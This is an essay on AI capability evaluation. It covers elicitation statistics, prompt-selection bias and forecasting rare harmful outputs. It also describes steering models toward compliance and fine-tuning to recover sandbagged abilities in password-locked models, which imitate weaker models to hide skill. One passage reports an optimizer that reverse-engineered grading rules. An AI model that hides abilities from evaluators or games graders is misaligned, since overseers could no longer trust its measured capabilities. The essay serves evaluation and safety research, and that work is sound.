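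The tail can matter after only a few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the same Llama model solves problems from one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. With the measured rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Newer models on longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-building tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If all the tasks were equally difficult, it would be expected to solve about 22 within three. It solved ten tasks every time and 11 never, so most tasks were consistently easy or consistently hard for it.

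Evaluators know the least about these low-rate items. An item with a true success rate of 1% produces no successes in 30 runs about 74% of the time, and then it looks the same as an item the model can't solve at all.

### Picking a lucky prompt

Estimates of $Q$ can also be too high. Suppose ten prompts each truly solve an item 10% of the time, and an evaluator runs each one ten times. Some will do better than others by chance, and the evaluator will pick one of those as the best. Fowler and colleagues give a formula for the average result of the apparent winner. With $m$ equally good prompts and $G$ runs of each, it is:

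$$\operatorname{E}[\text{best observed rate}] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=0}^{G-1}\left[1 - F(g)^m\right]$$

Here $F(g)$ is the chance that a single prompt succeeds in at most $g$ of its runs. For this example the answer is 26%, more than two and a half times the true rate.

| Runs of each prompt | Average best observed rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 15% | 10% |

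With one run per prompt, the best observed rate is the chance that at least one prompt succeeds, so single-run studies measure $U$. More runs shrink the error only slowly. Averaging over many items doesn't remove it, because picking the highest result biases the estimate upward on every item. Fowler and colleagues found that ten runs per model inflated their accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%.

The remedy is to set aside the runs used to select the prompt, run the chosen prompt again on the same item, and base the estimate only on the new results. In the example, the new runs would average 10%. This estimate can be too low if the prompts do differ, because the prompt chosen from the first runs may not be the best one. On average, the true per-item best lies between the figure from the selection runs, which is too high, and the figure from the new runs, which is either too low or correct. Publishing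 both figures would show how much the choice of prompt still matters after luck is removed.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) chose how many of a small model's answers to combine in a majority vote for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Choosing and scoring on the same samples gave an apparent gain over a single answer of 14 points for one model and 17 for another. When choosing and scoring were separated, the gains fell to about 10–12 and 11–14 points, respectively.

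Luck also affects the search for a single best prompt, even though each prompt's score is an average over many items. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt on a test of detecting toxic comments. Most of the 36 came from automatic prompt optimizers, which propose new prompts, test them and keep the best. All the prompts were run on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. The score was accuracy on whichever of eight groups of comments the model handled worst, with toxic and non-toxic comments weighted equally.

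To estimate the largest gain that chance alone would produce, they drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments, using the same resample for every prompt. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its gain in each resample, so that on average no prompt was better than the starting one, and recorded the largest remaining gain. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the best real gain, 1.9 points, was smaller than chance would be expected to produce.

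Most of the prompts still changed how readily the model labelled a comment as toxic, which improved its accuracy on one kind of comment and worsened it on the other. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, more than the 1.4 expected by chance. Across two of their benchmarks, Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that produced significant gains on the initially worst group. But none of those gains held up when they tried the prompts on two other models, so a prompt chosen for one model may be a poor choice for a newer one.

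### What prompt optimization adds in practice

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, gave each model its own optimized prompt for each task. They tested five unnamed models from 2024 on eight tasks. On school mathematics, the average score rose from 82.3% to 87.8%. One model went from 81.3% to 93.0%, and from joint third place to first, while another lost 1.3 points. (The optimized scores printed for MMLU are identical to those for school mathematics and don't match the paper's own account of which model won, so they are presumably a copying error.)

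Some of the largest gains came from fixing the output format. One model had been returning empty fields when asked to extract data from delivery notes, and an optimized prompt raised its score from 24.6% to 73.1%. In a mathematics example, a model correctly concluded that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years, but the grading script took the last number, 10, as the answer. The optimized prompt told the model to put its answer at the end, which improved the score even though a person could already have found the correct answer in the original response.

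Newer models may have less to gain from a better single prompt. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of optimizer, mostly on Qwen3.8-flash, a 2026 reasoning model, and found no significant gains in accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the best prompt scored 88.6% and the original 87.3%, a difference within the variation from rerunning the same prompt. Optimization also failed when the model lacked the knowledge or had too few tokens to finish. Most of their other tests used only 20 final examples, so they could easily have missed modest gains.

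In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), however, optimized prompts lifted Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite above two models that had started ahead of it on chess puzzles. Existing optimizers can miss better prompts. A new search method in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) beat them by up to 14% on four of six benchmarks with the same number of model calls. An optimizer's result is therefore a lower bound on $S$, provided that it holds on fresh items.

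The same prompt edit can help on one type of task and hurt on another, which is one reason to choose prompts per question. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed thousands of revisions made by prompt optimizers. Revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains about 6 points larger on tasks that require following a sequence of steps, and with results about 3 points worse on mathematics, though the second figure could be due to chance. Only two of the 60 associations they tested remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

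In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared per-question prompts with a single template. They trained a small model to predict, from only the text of a question and prompt, whether the prompt would succeed in more than half its runs. It was right 84% of the time. Their method uses these predictions to find weaknesses in a prompt and revise it, without checking the revised answers against the answer key. The table averages their reported results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, over eight benchmarks.

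| Method | Prompt chosen for | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | | 67.8% |
| APE | whole task | 69.0% |
| TextGrad | whole task | 69.8% |
| Self-Refine | each question | 67.0% |
| Pro-Refine | each question | 68.6% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | each question | 73.1% |

Their own method gained 5.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the better of the two template methods. But the other two per-question methods did worse than that template method, and Self-Refine did slightly worse than no optimization. $Q$ can't be lower than $S$ when both come from the same set of prompts, but a procedure that has to choose prompts without knowing the answers can choose bad ones. Each benchmark had at most 100 test questions, so differences of a few points on any one benchmark could be noise.

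Chen and colleagues conclude that optimization can bring out more of a model's ability but can't take it past its limits. They argue that differences between models are substantially larger than any gain from prompts, which is true on most of their benchmarks but not all. On a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, GPT-4o scored 58% without optimization, below two much smaller Llama models at 63% and 64%. Three of the five optimization methods raised its score to between 67% and 71%, above both Llama models, but Self-Refine lowered it to 56%.

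### When the prompt supplies the answer

If any prompt is allowed, $Q$ is close to 100% for almost any model. An evaluator could add "Reply with Vientiane" to the question about the capital of Laos, and do the same for other items with short answers. The score would then measure whether the model can copy the answer from the prompt. A per-item best is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator states which prompts are permitted and excludes any that supply the answer.

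Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a related result about prompts made of ordinary text. If a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, take its answer from the prompt and give that same answer to every question with the same length and final token. They also show that a prompt's success carries over reliably to new questions only if the sample used to find it is large compared with the prompt's length. Per-query elicitation has a sample of one question, so a long prompt could score well by containing the solution.

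Picking the best prompt for each question can inflate the score even if no prompt contains the answer. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and one prompt adds "answer yes if unsure" while another adds "answer no if unsure". Whenever the model is unsure, one of the two will lead it to the right answer, and an evaluator who picks that prompt using the answer key will record a success. Fresh runs won't expose the problem, because the chosen prompt will keep producing the right answer. Some of the prompts in the toxic-comment study differed from the starting prompt only in this way.

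Table B could arise in the same way. If its items are yes-or-no questions, a model with no relevant knowledge could produce the whole table, and $Q$ would still be 100%. One check is to repeat the search with a deliberately false answer key. If the search finds prompts that produce the false answers just as often, the apparent gain comes from the search rather than the model's knowledge.

An optimizer can also learn how the grader works. Yang and Li report that one optimizer raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 on a financial analysis task by 14 points. About 3.5 of those points came from reconstructing the scoring rules from feedback on failed answers, including the wording that violations score zero. The rest came from clearer task instructions. The two scores they print are nearly 19 points apart, so this split is approximate. Reconstructing the scoring rules raises the test score but doesn't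 help someone who wants the analysis itself.

### Recognising a correct answer

The other condition is that someone must be able to recognise success. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, includes a per-item best score but labels it impossible to deploy, because choosing the best output for each question requires the correct answers. If nobody outside the evaluation can make that choice, $Q$ measures what the model and the answer key can achieve together.

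The benefit of repeated attempts therefore depends on the user's verifier, meaning any way to tell a successful output from a failed one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives a different wrong answer each time in the remaining 30%. The table shows each of four users' chance of ending up with the correct answer. The imperfect check accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its user picks an accepted answer at random.

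| User | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a perfect check | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Has an imperfect check | 27% | 78% | 79% |
| Takes the most common answer | 30% | 35% | 11% |
| Picks an answer at random | 30% | 30% | 30% |

More attempts make a correct answer more likely to appear but don't make it easier to recognise, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out. The random guesser gains nothing from the extra attempts. Majority voting improves accuracy slightly at first and then lowers it, because with enough votes the most common answer wins, and here that answer is wrong. Voting is reliable when the correct answer is the most common one, which is certain if the model gives it more than half the time.

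For weak models on hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna found that voting over 64 answers was less accurate than using a single answer on 57% of graduate-level science questions for one small model and on 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both, because a few questions gained a lot. Iyengar reports a similar limit on mathematics problems. With enough samples, Llama 3 8B produced a correct answer to 98% of the problems, but the majority vote was right on only about 43%.

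An imperfect check also has a ceiling. Let the model succeed with chance $p$, and let the check accept correct outputs with chance $\tau$ and wrong ones with chance $f$. As the number of attempts grows, Iyengar shows, a user who picks at random from the accepted outputs approaches a success rate of:

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

This is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. With $\tau$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, the ceiling is 67% when the model succeeds one time in ten. When it succeeds one time in a hundred, the ceiling is only 15%, because the wrong outputs that pass the check outnumber the correct ones. The rarely solved items that govern pass@k therefore need the most reliable check. Using several models as judges helps less than one might hope, since a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

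A user attacking a computer can often tell almost perfectly whether an attempt worked, because they either gain access or don't. They can try every prompt repeatedly and may do better than $Q$, which allows only one run of the best prompt. For written advice that the user can't test, choosing each item's prompt with an answer key may give a success rate far higher than the user would get, and the typical-prompt average $T$ may be a closer estimate.

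## How evaluators can bound what they did not try

Suppose an evaluator draws 60 wordings of one item at random from a large pool, runs each of them once, and gets 60 failures. The pool may still contain wordings that work. Let $q$ be the chance that a newly drawn wording solves the item on a single run. The chance of 60 failures in a row is then $(1-q)^{60}$. The 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which 60 failures would happen only 5% of the time:

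$$(1-q)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

If a user draws 50 more wordings from the same pool and runs each once, the chance of at least one success at that limit is:

$$1-(1-q)^{50} = 1-0.05^{50/60} \approx 92\%$$

So a user who makes slightly fewer attempts than the evaluator could still have a 92% chance of success. That is the worst case consistent with the test result, and the true value of $q$ may be far below 4.9%, or zero. An evaluator who thought every value of $q$ equally likely before the test would put the user's chance at 45% after it.

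More draws lower the limit, but slowly. To bring the user's chance of success at the limit down to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the user makes, or about 2,900 failures for 50 attempts. At about $10 a run, as on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, testing a single item would cost about $29,000.

Both calculations assume that the user and the evaluator draw independently from the same distribution of prompts. If one language model wrote all 60 wordings, a user who writes in another style draws from a different distribution. A user who reads each failed output and revises the prompt isn't drawing at random. The limit also applies to a single item only if all 60 failures come from that item. If they come from 60 different items, they limit the average success rate over items of that kind, and the model could still solve 1 in 25 such items every time.

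Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful output should change someone's estimate of the harm rate. Suppose the model's true rate is either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests) produce no harmful output, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. When the higher candidate rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output would not double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. Larger tests are therefore a poor way to rule out rare successes, and evaluators need to get more information from each run or search more effectively.

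### Estimating many prompts from a partial grid

Running 60 wordings of every item is expensive, but an evaluator who wants to know how scores vary between prompts can leave most of the grid empty. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method for this called PromptEval:

1. Choose which prompts to run on which items. At each step, pick one of the prompts with the fewest runs so far and pair it with one of the items with the fewest runs.
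2. Fit a statistical model to the results, with one number for how well each prompt works and one for how hard each item is.
3. Use the model to predict the results that are missing from the grid.
4. Average the observed and predicted results for each prompt, then sort the prompts by score.

In the simplest version, the chance that the language model solves item $i$ with prompt $j$ is:

$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

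Here $\theta_j$ is the strength of the prompt and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the item. A prompt of strength 1 solves an item of difficulty 1 half the time and an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time. Each result therefore helps to estimate its whole row and column. If a prompt happened to get only hard items, a simple average would underestimate the prompt's strength, but this method adjusts for the items' difficulty.

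On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could estimate how scores were spread over 100 prompt templates with about as many model runs as it takes to run two templates on the whole test. The middle of the spread took few runs to estimate, but the extremes took more. That is awkward for safety evaluations, because the top of the spread matters most. They suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve.

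PromptEval covers only a fixed list of prompts, so it can't predict the score of a prompt that nobody has written yet. It also gives each prompt one strength for all items, which leaves out item-by-wording effects. In table B, every wording and every item averages 50%, so the model would predict a 50% chance for every combination. That is correct for the four wordings' overall scores, but it misses that each item has two wordings that always work. PromptEval is therefore useful for estimating success under a typical prompt or the best single prompt, but much less useful for per-query elicitation.

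### Forecasting the best prompt in a larger pool

A single failed run looks the same whether the prompt would work one time in a hundred or one time in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) directly measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled output to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour being tested. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

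The forecast relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues first transform each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. For many distributions, the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ then follows a simple pattern near the top:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

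The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They extend the line to the rarer prompts that a larger sample would contain and convert the result back into a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution whose tail has this shape.

The table works through an example with two measured points instead of ten.

| Rank of prompt | Elicitation probability | $-\ln p$ | Score $\psi$ |
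|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by about 0.41, which multiplies $-\ln p$ by two-thirds. The best prompt in a test of 1,000 would work about once in 10,000 runs, so the evaluator would almost certainly see only failures. The best of 100,000 prompts would work about once in 60 runs, so a user who found it and ran it 100 times would have an 81% chance of at least one success.

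Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it from the tested model's token probabilities without sampling outputs. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

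The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. A safety margin based on such a forecast would need to allow for errors that large.

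A smaller experiment was closer to what an evaluator would do. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each output contained a key word from the instructions. The average error was about 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. This was probably an easier forecasting problem, because the probabilities were large enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

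The forecasts apply only to non-adaptive users, who send more prompts of the same kind without changing them based on the model's answers, but Jones and colleagues say real adversaries may adapt. They also tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, so extending the line to billions of prompts assumes it stays straight. A related paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), trains models to make such forecasts more accurate. It points out that ordinary safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the shape of the tail, in which case a forecast may still be too low.

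The main experiments measured how likely a model was to give a known answer that it had been trained to withhold. But in dangerous capability tests, a task such as hacking has many possible solutions, so an evaluator can't calculate the total probability of success from one known text. The evaluator would have to sample complete attempts, and couldn't practically measure an elicitation probability as low as one in a million that way.

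### Sampling rare outputs from an altered model

Importance sampling makes rare outputs cheaper to measure. The evaluator makes an altered version of the model that produces the behaviour more often, samples from that version, and corrects for the alteration. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this formula for $k$ sampled outputs:

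$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if output $x_i$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares how likely the two versions are to produce that output. Suppose the altered version succeeds in half its runs, and each successful output is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimate for the original is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 runs to produce five such successes.

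The researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. They altered the models by activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling to reach matching estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. A single run can miss most of the requests that a model would answer harmfully if asked many times. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once on each, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

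Rewording had an even larger effect on some requests, so evaluators can infer very little about one wording from an accurate estimate for another. Grok-3, a language model from xAI, wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the safeguards. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a harm probability of about one in a million in its original wording and 19% in the most effective rewording. The first figure is only approximate because it is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

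Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but many outside evaluators don't. It also depends on finding a useful alteration. Steering a model towards compliance works because the model already has the knowledge and usually withholds it. Nobody has shown that a similar change makes a model much more likely to solve a hard hacking task. If the altered version never succeeds in the sample, the estimate is zero, even if the original would occasionally succeed in some other way.

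### Fine-tuning as a stronger search

If only one very unusual prompt works, an evaluator is unlikely to find it by drawing prompts at random, and results from the other prompts may not reveal that it exists. To test elicitation techniques, researchers build password-locked models, which can do a task when the prompt contains a particular string of characters and perform badly otherwise. These models are an extreme case of within-item variance, and they are useful for testing because the researchers know the ability is there.

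Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) can recover the ability without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough, even if they came from a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts, also often worked when someone could grade the answers, but somewhat less reliably.

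The Elicitation Game, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several techniques on models with hidden abilities. Some were password-locked, and others were also "circuit-broken", meaning that further training diverted their internal activity away from useful answers. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities in that study, while activation steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

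Le and colleagues partly overturned the result for steering. Ordinary steering pushes a model's internal activity in some direction, but Le and colleagues set the activity along one direction to the value it has when the model performs well. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance in 11 password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% in a third. Results on code were mixed, and the method failed on circuit-broken models.

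Their explanation of why ordinary steering fails is also relevant to other searches. In one small model, accuracy stayed low until the internal value had moved about 61% of the way from its locked level to its unlocked level, then rose sharply. A search that moves the value only halfway may therefore produce the same low accuracy as a search for an ability the model doesn't have.

These internal methods need examples of the model performing well, and an evaluator whose every prompt has failed on an item may have none. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of good and bad performances, and a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But directions did not carry over between abilities hidden in different ways. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional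 networks*, recovered some performance by switching off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different places in the text. They also needed examples of good performance, which they compared with deliberately bad performance to choose the heads.

Fine-tuning needs demonstrations, but perhaps very few. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' (2025) *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained models to underperform in ways that were hard to detect, and another team tried to identify those models. Prompting was unreliable, partly because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the evaluation restored their full performance. Demonstrations from other tasks did not work, and neither did training the models to stop refusing.

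The same training sometimes improved models that had hidden nothing, so higher performance after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a prompt could have brought out the ability. The training may have taught the model something or just improved its answer format. A large improvement from one demonstration suggests that the model already had most of the ability, because one demonstration can't teach much virology. A large improvement from thousands is much harder to interpret.

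### When a failed search limits the risk

Whether elicitation can set an upper limit on risk depends on whom or what the evaluator is standing in for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might behave if real use brings out an ability that testing didn't.

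For human adversaries, the essay compares evaluators with likely attackers, as Barnett and Thiergart do. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people, and more skilled ones, than the likely pool of terrorists acting alone. The team is not more capable than the entire community working with open models, but both the team and lone attackers can use whatever that community publishes. The evaluator has to repeat the test when better scaffolds or training methods appear. A developer can do this if it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can still change or withdraw access.

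For abilities that prompts don't bring out, Redwood Research sets out the steps that an argument from fine-tuning would need. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it must also underperform on the training tasks. The training must penalise underperformance, and it must actually remove what it penalises. The essay mainly discusses deliberate underperformance, but suggests that similar arguments should work for other causes. Each step can fail:

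- The training tasks may not include the hidden ability. With ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing, a model could underperform on just one of the test tasks, and training on the other five might not fix it. The failure of off-task training in the auditing game makes this more than a theoretical worry.
- People may not be able to demonstrate or recognise the model's best strategy. AI agents on one research benchmark checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the humans could make them worse.
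- The training may use too few examples, or a small amount of underperformance may have too little effect on the training signal to disappear.
- The ability may depend on what the model learns during a long task, and short training examples may never exercise it.

The auditing game also used demonstrations from a stronger model. The most capable model in the world has no stronger model to copy, and for some dangerous tasks nobody may be willing or able to write a good demonstration. Fine-tuning also doesn't give a model the tools or tokens it lacks.

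Tests on locked models can only show whether a technique restores performance that researchers have already seen, not whether it would reach an ability that nobody knows about. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

Even so, such tests can help evaluators judge how much evidence a failed search provides. Kaur shows that this depends on how often the search succeeds when the model is dangerous and when it isn't. Suppose those rates are 90% and 10%. One failed search then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. In the earlier comparison between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. If both rates are 90%, a failed search provides no evidence. These rates are invented, but an evaluator could estimate real ones by running the same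 search on models that hide the ability and on models that lack it.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator with 100 tasks that a script can grade could reasonably start with the elicitation protocol that the AI Security Institute published in July 2025. Under this protocol, researchers set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, run a pilot, keep test material from leaking into development, and record negative results as well as positive ones. The institute matches its elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of particular kinds of attacker. The evaluator should first choose which kind of attacker to model, because that determines which wordings, scaffolds and token budgets belong in the test.

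The table gives an invented plan, with a pilot of the size that Messing recommends.

| Stage | Items | Wordings per item | Runs per wording | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 3 | 5 | 450 |
| Survey | 100 | 6 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Search on failed items | 40 | 60 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Confirmation | 70 | 1 | 20 | 1,400 |

The pilot should use practice items that don't count towards the final result. The evaluator reads the failed outputs, fixes any spurious failures, and estimates how much of the variance comes from items, wordings and chance. The evaluator can then use those estimates to decide how to divide the survey's runs among items, wordings and repeats. If run-to-run noise is small, for instance, the evaluator could replace the second run of each wording with a new wording. If even the survey requires too many runs, PromptEval's balanced sampling can spread fewer runs over the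 same grid.

The evaluator may also be able to stop parts of the survey early. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that tracks the uncertainty in each item and in groups of items. It stops collecting data when an estimate is precise enough or when more data barely improves it. Pilditch (2026) tested it in *Knowing When to Stop* in nine settings, with about 200 items and ten runs per item. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average.

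Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, so if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop. The nine main tests never triggered this rule, because even the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An evaluator can first run the tool in "shadow mode", in which it reports when it would have stopped but lets the test finish.

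Optstop assumes that items arrive in random order and that results within a group are interchangeable. Choosing items because they have failed can break those assumptions, so the evaluator should turn the tool off before the search. The aim also changes from estimating an average precisely to finding a single success.

Suppose the model fails 40 items in all 12 survey runs. Some of these failures may be bad luck, since a model that solves an item in 10% of runs on average across newly drawn wordings still has at least a 28% chance of failing all 12. The evaluator then draws 60 new wordings for each failed item and runs each one once. If the model solves 10 of the 40 items this way, 30 remain. The evaluator should finish these random draws before trying anything adaptive and record their results separately, because the zero-success bound applies only to them.

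The evaluator then searches the remaining 30 items as hard as the chosen attacker could. Someone with the right expertise reads the failed outputs, revises the prompts, changes the scaffold, and raises the token budget where a run stopped too soon. If attackers could fine-tune the model, or if its abilities seem hidden, the evaluator also fine-tunes it on similar items that are not in the test. These searches may find successes that random draws would miss, but there is no simple formula for what a failed search rules out. The evaluator should report what the searchers tried, how long they spent, and how often the same methods succeeded on models with known hidden abilities.

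For each solved item, the evaluator runs the best prompt 20 more times and uses only these new runs to estimate that prompt's success rate, because the earlier results helped to select it. The example has 70 such items, 60 from the survey and 10 from the random draws. Items solved by the adaptive searches would need the same confirmation. One genuine success proves the ability, so the new runs mainly show how reliable it is.

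For the items that remain unsolved, 60 failures give an upper limit of 4.9% for any one item. But the evaluator tested 40 items, and by chance a few limits could be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 40 at once, the evaluator can replace the 5% in the first calculation with 5% divided by 40. This raises the limit to about 10.5%:

$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{40}\right)^{1/60} \approx 10.5\%$$

If the adaptive searches solve none of the 30 items, evaluators could publish a statement that the model failed each item with 60 wordings, drawn from a named source and run once each in a named scaffold with a 10-million-token budget. They would add that, with 95% confidence across all 40 items searched, the model solves each of the 30 in less than 10.5% of runs when given prompts from that source under those conditions. They should also say that this limit does not cover other scaffolds, larger budgets,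 fine-tuned versions of the model, or users who revise their prompts after a failure.

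## How well motivated users elicit capabilities

There are two opposed views of how much users can get out of a model by revising their prompts after each reply.

One view is that users elicit capabilities better than evaluators do. A popular model has far more users than evaluators, and each user can spend weeks on a single goal. Users share what works, and they can keep trying after the evaluation ends, using scaffolds that did not exist when it was run.

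The opposite view is that evaluators elicit capabilities better than users do. Evaluators can hire experts, test a version of the model without refusal training, grade attempts against known answers and pay for thousands of runs. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes one such expert, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot before its release.

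Controlled trials can test parts of both views. Most compare people who have a model with people who don't, which measures how much ability the model adds. To learn about elicitation, researchers also need to compare people who have a model with the model working alone. If the people do worse than the same model given one plain prompt, they are losing ability that the plain prompt would have elicited. If they do better, they have either elicited more from the model or contributed something of their own, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

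### Novices in biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on hard questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people from outside the sciences answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding task, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

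Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models working alone often did better still. The table compares them with the novices who used models.

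| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

On these written tests, each model working alone got a plain prompt with no worked examples, so its score is close to what a typical prompt achieves. On the first two tests, the novices scored below that level, despite having several models and plenty of time. They were presumably much further below what the best prompt for each item would achieve.

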